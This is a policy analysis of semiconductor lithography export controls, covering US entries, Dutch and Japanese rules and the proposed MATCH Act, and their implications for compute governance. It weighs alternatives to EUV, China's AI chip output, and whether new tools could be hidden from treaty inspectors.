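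The rule defines a scanner's resolution by the Rayleigh formula with a k₁ of 0.25. At 193 nm, a scanner needs an NA of at least 1.07 to reach 45 nm. Immersion scanners exceed that, but dry scanners have a maximum NA of about 0.93, which gives a resolution of 52 nm. The 45 nm limit therefore separates immersion scanners from dry ones, and Canon's new dry scanner is in the less restricted group.

Canon claims its imprint machine prints 14 nm lines, well within the 45 nm threshold, and its overlay of about 2.4 nm places it in 3B993.f.2. An imprint machine with the overlay of about 1 nm that advanced processors need would fall under the stricter 3B001.f.5. A machine for flash or DRAM could stay in 3B993.f.2.

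The difference between these categories matters because Canon builds its machines in Japan. Under the rule, the United States claims jurisdiction over some foreign-made tools if they rely on American technology or contain a chip made with it. This jurisdiction covers shipments to China in general for EUV scanners and for imprint machines with overlay below 1.5 nm, but it covers today's Canon machine and templates only when certain blacklisted companies are involved. Both cases have exclusions, and Washington has so far given allies time to adopt matching rules.

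Which category applies could depend on how Canon measures overlay. For scanners, the rule specifies the error between two layers printed by the same machine, but it specifies no method for imprint machines. Canon's machine aligns more accurately with its own layers than with a scanner's, so a future model could meet the 1.5 nm threshold when measured against its own layers but miss it when measured against a scanner's.

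The entry for templates covers only those used to make chips on the 3A001 list, whereas the rule also controls EUV masks for other chips, and does so worldwide. A chip factory that isn't on the blacklist could therefore import templates more easily than EUV masks. The rule also covers the electron-beam writers that make advanced masks, so China would find it harder to import the equipment to make templates itself.

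The entries for chipmaking equipment do not name superconducting cavities, undulators or other accelerator parts, but 3B001 includes components "specially designed" for the tools it lists, and 3B993.f.3 covers anything designed to raise a listed scanner's throughput by more than 1%. Pat Gelsinger claims that xLight's laser would raise throughput by 30 to 40%, so the finished light source would very probably need a licence. A cavity designed for ordinary physics research fits neither description, but other American rules might still block its sale, particularly those based on how the buyer plans to use it.

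The rule also covers some of the less developed alternatives. Substrate's X-ray tool would fall under the same entry as an EUV scanner, and another entry covers machines that write on wafers with fine electron beams. Lace's machine uses helium atoms instead of light, X-rays, an electron beam or a stamp, so no entry for advanced lithography equipment clearly describes it.

### Dutch and Japanese rules

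The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling EUV scanners to China since 2019 and extended its restrictions to the best DUV machines in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. In 2024 it took over Washington's licensing of two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, according to amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece that cites ASML's disclosures. Chinese companies can still buy these models if the Dutch government grants a licence.

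Japan added immersion scanners and other advanced equipment to its own export control list on 23 July 2023, according to a footnote in the Federal Register. The listing applies to exports to every country, so Nikon needs a licence to sell such a machine anywhere abroad.

The American limit of 45 nm for imprint machines matches the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls. The United States added the two overlay limits itself. Japan and the Netherlands belong to the Arrangement and base their national lists on its list. Canon therefore probably needs a Japanese licence to send its machine to China, whatever American law requires.

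Japan does not appear to have closed the gap with American rules in 2026. In June, ChinaTalk reported that many in Washington still thought allies were moving too slowly. Japan and the Netherlands let their companies service tools in Chinese factories, including tools they could no longer sell there. American toolmakers are not allowed to service tools in Chinese factories that make advanced chips.

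### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would force allies to close these gaps. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two main parts. One would ban sales of immersion DUV scanners to anyone in China. The other names five Chinese companies (SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei), and officials would normally refuse licences to supply or service equipment at any of their plants.

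The bill's country-wide ban does not mention nanoimprint machines, but its list of companies could still deprive Canon of its two most obvious Chinese customers, YMTC and CXMT. YMTC makes flash and CXMT makes DRAM, the two products for which nanoimprint is best suited.

Allies would have to adopt equivalent controls within a set period, after which Washington would apply its own rules to their companies. The Senate text gives them 150 days, with one possible extension of up to 90 days, and the House text gives them 240, according to amuse on X.

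The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Earlier drafts would have banned ASML and others from servicing restricted tools, but lawmakers had softened this to a requirement for American permission.

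The Dutch government and the European Union object mainly to Washington imposing rules on foreign companies. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said allies should decide on export controls together, but the bill's main sponsor, Senator Pete Ricketts, refused to change it, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*. Companies could also face conflicting laws. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that China adopted decrees this year threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

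### Do controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, argues that tighter controls will make China develop competing tools faster. Global Times' *ASML chief warns tighter China restrictions would speed rival tools* quotes a Reuters interview in which he asked how long someone put in a desert would take to make their own garden. He accepts some restrictions on security grounds but told the Financial Times that excessive ones create desperation, according to Berliner Zeitung's *USA sperren ASML-Technologie für China*. He has a commercial interest, since China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's sales.

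Supporters of the bill reply that China will replace ASML as soon as it can, whatever the West sells it. Representative John Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, said Beijing would "inevitably" use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push ASML out. If so, selling China more machines only helps it in the meantime. In Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calls the bill critical to American and allied dominance in advanced chipmaking.

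China began working on EUV before anyone denied it the machines. Du, Li and colleagues published their work on a Chinese EUV mask in 2013, six years before the Dutch government stopped ASML's first EUV sale to China. But this early research shows only that China wanted the technology, and export controls could still have made it spend more and move faster.

The best figure in support of Fouquet's view comes from the broker Bernstein, as reported by the Hindustan Times. Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, while controls were tightening. Chinese chipmakers had reason to try local tools in case foreign ones became unavailable. Such trials would matter a great deal to local toolmakers, who need factories willing to test early machines and report their faults. But government investment also grew, so it is unclear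 from this figure how much of the rise the controls caused.

Lithography fits Fouquet's argument less well. Controls have been strictest there, so by his reasoning desperation should have produced lithography substitutes first. Yet Aishengna reportedly planned only about five immersion scanners for 2026, and China's EUV prototype had not made a working chip by October. So far, technical difficulty seems to have mattered more than motivation.

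Chinese chipmakers also continued to prefer ASML's machines when they could get them. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, and Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. As Fouquet's argument implies, these purchases took orders that might have gone to Chinese toolmakers. They also supplied the machines that SMIC uses to make AI processors for Huawei, which the bill's supporters want to prevent.

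The ban on EUV sales has hampered Chinese chipmaking for seven years, even if it also strengthened the effort to build a Chinese scanner. Without EUV, Chinese chipmakers use DUV multiple patterning for their most advanced chips, and industry insiders put the yield at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. At that yield, a factory needs twice as many wafers to make the same number of working chips, and each wafer takes more steps. Bernstein analyst David Dai says the chipmakers cannot shrink their chips any further with the tools they have.

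A new ban on DUV machines is more likely to speed up substitution than the EUV ban was, but it would also limit the production of AI chips sooner. China has been unable to buy any EUV scanner since 2019, so a DUV ban would give it little additional reason to develop EUV. It would give China much more reason to buy Aishengna's immersion scanners, which already exist and could improve quickly with more customers.

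Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran, expects that a complete ban on servicing would cause ASML's machines in China to pass to Aishengna, which could take them apart, study their data and hire ASML's local staff. Chinese engineers have already copied parts of older ASML machines, so Aishengna might gain more from the trained staff than from the machines. The revised bill reduces this risk if American officials grant enough licences, but it also leaves more advanced chip production running.

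Critics also say losing Chinese customers would leave ASML with less money for research. According to IO+, up to $9 billion in annual sales to China is at risk, but an analyst cited by Reuters expected ASML to lose only a single-digit percentage of its total sales because demand elsewhere would grow. ASML's large order backlog supports that estimate while chipmakers are short of capacity, though the loss would hurt the company more in a downturn.

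Fouquet's argument is stronger for nanoimprint than for EUV, because an imprint machine has no projection mirrors or EUV source to copy. Prinano has already placed one machine with a customer, and it would face little foreign competition for Chinese orders if Japan refused to license Canon's machines. Prinano would still need accurate alignment and durable templates, and Canon has spent more than a decade on both.

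## Effects on the governance of AI computing power

Export controls are one application of compute governance, the idea that governments can influence AI by controlling the chips it runs on. Others include registers of AI chips, reporting rules for large training runs, and proposed treaties that would ban the largest runs. All of these are easier while few companies can make advanced chips, and ASML's monopoly is one reason so few can.

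### The argument for controlling chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the first full argument for governing AI through computing power in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical objects that a government can count and an owner can withhold. Their argument has four premises. The most capable AI needs huge numbers of advanced chips. Few firms can make those chips, and in 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced kinds. Even fewer firms make the tools, and only ASML makes EUV machines. Finally, large purchases are hard to hide, because tens of thousands of chips need a large building, heavy cooling and tens of megawatts of electricity.

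Chinese companies are testing how advanced AI chips need to be. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI laboratory, tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reported that leading Chinese laboratories still relied largely on Nvidia for training. But DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Huawei chips in one data centre. Less advanced chips can therefore do much of the computing for AI, though this takes more chips, more electricity and more work on software.

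Recent proposals for governing AI computing power rely on other parts of the chip supply chain as well as ASML. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) drafts a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and would watch the production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the packaging that joins memory to processor. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in quantity for these chips and that TSMC dominates the packaging. A new lithography tool would not by itself create rivals to any of these companies.

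### Four outcomes for the chokepoint

The alternatives to EUV would affect who can make the chips and who sells the tools, but not how many chips a frontier model needs or how visible a large data centre is.

| Outcome | Makers of advanced AI processors | Suppliers of the critical tools | Effect on the chokepoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-electron laser in ASML's scanners | No change | ASML, with xLight supplying the light | Intact |
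| Nanoimprint in memory | No change | ASML for processors, ASML and Canon for memory | Intact for processors, partly moved to Japan for memory |
| Nanoimprint in processors | Perhaps a few more firms | ASML and Canon | Shared between the Netherlands and Japan |
| Complete Chinese tool | Chinese firms become more competitive | ASML and a Chinese company | Removed for China |

Chipmakers using a free-electron laser would still need ASML's scanner, and governments would have one more supplier to regulate. Inspectors who estimate chip output by counting scanners would need to raise their figures, since xLight claims its laser could increase a factory's output by 50%.

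Using nanoimprint to make memory chips would matter to AI mainly through DRAM, because HBM is stacked DRAM. If the three established makers adopted it, they would still be the ones supplying HBM. A Chinese memory maker could gain more, because HBM is scarce in China, but only if Japan licensed exports of Canon's machines or Prinano built one as good.

If Canon's nanoimprint tools could make advanced processors, ASML would lose its monopoly, but governments could still restrict exports of the tools. A government that wanted to deny another country advanced chips would need cooperation from Japan as well as the Netherlands, and both already license exports of chipmaking equipment. New firms might enter advanced chipmaking if the tools were cheaper, but they would still have to master hundreds of other steps. If the Chinese firm Prinano developed such tools instead of Canon, the effect would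 be the same as that of a Chinese EUV scanner.

A complete Chinese lithography tool would do the most damage to export controls, which work by denying China access to technology. Sastry and colleagues warned that denying China chips could eventually lead it to build a separate supply chain that other governments could not influence. Production in China would probably still be concentrated in a few large companies, however, so Beijing could monitor it and let foreign inspectors do the same. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, with China and the United States as the first two members of its governing council, could work with two toolmakers instead of one.

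China would have less reason to sign the treaty, though, because the draft rewards members with access to chips and chipmaking equipment, which a country with its own tools needs less. Such a country could also leave the treaty and keep producing chips. Scher and colleagues worry about such a withdrawal, so their draft lets the council cap annual chip production and requires its unanimous approval for transfers of chipmaking equipment.

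### What China makes without EUV

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026. Together they would match the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a model that began shipping in 2022. That is less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship this year. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, is aiming for 500,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

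Much of Huawei's output still depends on foreign parts. About 430,000 of the chips are the older Ascend 910C, which uses stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM and, in many cases, processor dies from TSMC. The other 1.07 million belong to the Ascend 950 family, which the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes with DUV multiple patterning. Of these, 750,000 use slower memory instead of HBM, 240,000 use Chinese HBM and 80,000 use smuggled HBM.

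Epoch AI considers HBM the tightest limit, and a rough count of wafers supports this. Each Ascend 950 has two dies of about 4 cm². If a wafer holds 130 such dies and 40% of them work, making 1.07 million chips a year takes about 3,400 wafers a month. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would be 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Even at a yield of 10%, Huawei would need fewer than 14,000.

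DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, disagrees. He told investors that the main constraint from 2026 to 2028 would be a shortage of advanced manufacturing capacity, 陳 reports. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* lends his view some support, forecasting that supply of the 950PR, the version without HBM, will also fall short of demand. SMIC also has to make phone processors and other companies' AI chips. HBM supply probably limits how many of its best AI chips China can make, while factory capacity may limit output of the simpler ones.

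Yield affects chip design as well as the number of chips produced. Huawei reduced its dies from about 6.7 cm² in the 910C to 4 cm² in the 950, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason.

Lithography will matter more later in the decade. SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, counting only Chinese-made memory for Huawei, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from about 3-fold to 9-fold. A better patterning tool would therefore add little to China's output of AI chips today but could add much more after 2028.

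### How few tools would be enough

A chipmaker would need about 56,000 wafers a year to produce one million AI accelerators, about a sixth of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026. This assumes that each accelerator has two 8 cm² dies and that each wafer holds 60 dies, of which 60%, or 36, work.

With 20 imprinted layers, those wafers need 1.1 million passes. An imprint cluster that prints 90 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time makes about 550,000 passes a year, so two clusters would be enough. A single ASML scanner at its rated speed could do the same work, as could eight or nine crude Chinese scanners that each printed 30 wafers an hour and ran half the time.

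The result in this example depends mostly on the assumed 60% yield. The next table uses the simple yield formula and includes only defects from imprinting.

| Fatal flaws per cm² in each imprinted layer | Yield | Wafers per year | Imprint clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0032 | 60% | 56,000 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 20% | 165,000 | 6 |
| 0.03 | 0.8% | 4 million | about 150 |

The highest random defect level in Canon's 2026 tests was 0.03. At that level, the chipmaker would need more than five times SMIC's forecast capacity for 2026, so a shortage of imprint machines would not be its main problem. Smaller dies would help a great deal. With four 4 cm² dies in each accelerator and 130 dies on a wafer, the yield at 0.03 would rise to 9%, and about 12 clusters would be enough. Switching off faulty parts of each die would further reduce the number of clusters needed.

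Yield is therefore a much bigger barrier than the number of tools. Even dozens of machines add little to the supply of AI chips until their yield is good, after which two or three are enough to matter and an export control that lets a few through has largely failed. EUV scanners already have good yield, so even a few smuggled ones matter.

Memory would remain a separate barrier. If each accelerator used eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as Nvidia's Blackwell does, a million accelerators would need eight million stacks. Huawei's 2026 chips use about one million stacks of Chinese HBM.

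### Whether the tools could be hidden

ASML sells only a few dozen EUV scanners a year and services them afterwards, so it knows where nearly all of them are. Nanoimprint and free-electron-laser lithography would leave different evidence of their use.

An accelerator is the easiest to see. Building a 200-metre machine like KEK's next to a chip factory would be conspicuous unless it were underground. Its electricity use would be less revealing. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, mainly by their cooling equipment, and KEK's machine would draw 7 MW. The machine's purpose would also be ambiguous, since research laboratories build similar ones.

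An imprint machine would be the hardest to detect from outside. By Canon's figures, it draws roughly 100 kW, about as much as 100 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten say a data centre of that size fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive features. But the machine is useless without a chip factory around it, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) likewise call a covert chip supply chain very difficult to build and suggest that whistleblower programmes may be enough to expose one.

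A more plausible way to cheat is to make AI chips with imprint machines in a factory that officially makes flash memory or photonic chips. Satellite images could not show the difference, so inspectors would have to go inside and check the products. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes such inspections, along with surveillance to detect new factories.

Inspectors could also track nanoimprint templates, because a factory has to keep replacing them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes an international register of the tools and components critical for advanced chips. A register that listed only parts for EUV scanners would miss templates, the electron-beam writers that make them and the superconducting cavities in the accelerators that drive free-electron lasers.

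China's EUV prototype stayed out of public view for most of 2025, until Reuters reported on it. Earlier that year, ASML's chief executive had said China would need "many, many years" to reach that stage, according to Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The team that built the prototype often bought its used parts at online auctions, so those purchases would not have appeared in records of new sales. Intelligence agencies may have known about the prototype earlier, and a production line would be harder to hide than a single prototype.

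### Cloud access, smuggling and better algorithms

Some of the best objections to chip controls don't involve lithography. For example, a company that cannot buy advanced chips may be able to rent them from a cloud provider in another country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls rely on governments being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries and block cloud access to equivalent computing power, but do not themselves provide any of these abilities.

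Smuggling and stockpiling have helped China more than any new tool so far. In 2024, Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through a shell company, and about a third of its 2026 chips use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. But smuggling is hard to scale up. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese suppliers, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

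Smuggling and cloud access are also easier to reverse than the loss of a chokepoint. Governments can require cloud providers to identify their customers, and smuggled chips wear out. But governments could not take back a working Chinese scanner or the knowledge of how to build it. Smuggling and cloud access are therefore strong reasons to improve enforcement, but they don't make it much less important who makes the tools.

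Algorithmic progress is a more serious objection. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 H100s to train today, it would need only 10,000 in about two years at the slow rate, or in about seven months at the fast rate. Koopmanschap and Barten say that detection becomes much harder below 10,000, and that a determined state might hide more than that.

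Sastry and colleagues reply that better algorithms help everyone, so the companies with the most chips should still build the most capable models. Control over chips would then continue to affect who leads in AI, but it would do less to keep a given dangerous capability out of reach, because each year more people would have enough chips to reproduce it.

### Whether the alternatives will arrive in time to matter

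Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to preserve their ability to restrain AI. He lists a new way of making chips among the developments that could end that ability, but considers it unlikely in the near term because new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature. He recommends acting soon but sets no deadline, because governments may not recognise the point of no return when they reach it.

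The proposed controls mostly have shorter timetables than the alternatives to EUV. The MATCH Act would give allies only months to adopt matching export rules. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days of a treaty, and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. Building controls into the chips is probably the slowest measure, and they expect these controls to take two to five years to develop.

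Neither xLight's prototype nor China's first working EUV chips are due before 2028, and nanoimprint has no credible date for advanced processors. Langdao Silex promises to commercialise its light source within three to five years, according to The Tribune, but the light source is only one part of a scanner. Analysts cited by 陳 think China needs at least ten years to match today's EUV technology.

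China's expansion of DUV production could weaken the chokepoint sooner. 陳 reports that Chinese chipmakers plan to raise advanced production from about 30,000 wafers a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. That target looks very ambitious, particularly if the MATCH Act stops sales of immersion scanners. Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, which assumes rapid growth in Chinese HBM production, has Huawei producing 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

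ASML's monopoly will probably remain useful to governments until at least 2030. By the end of 2030, even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress Barnett cites, matching today's AI capabilities would take about one-eightieth of the computing power it takes now.
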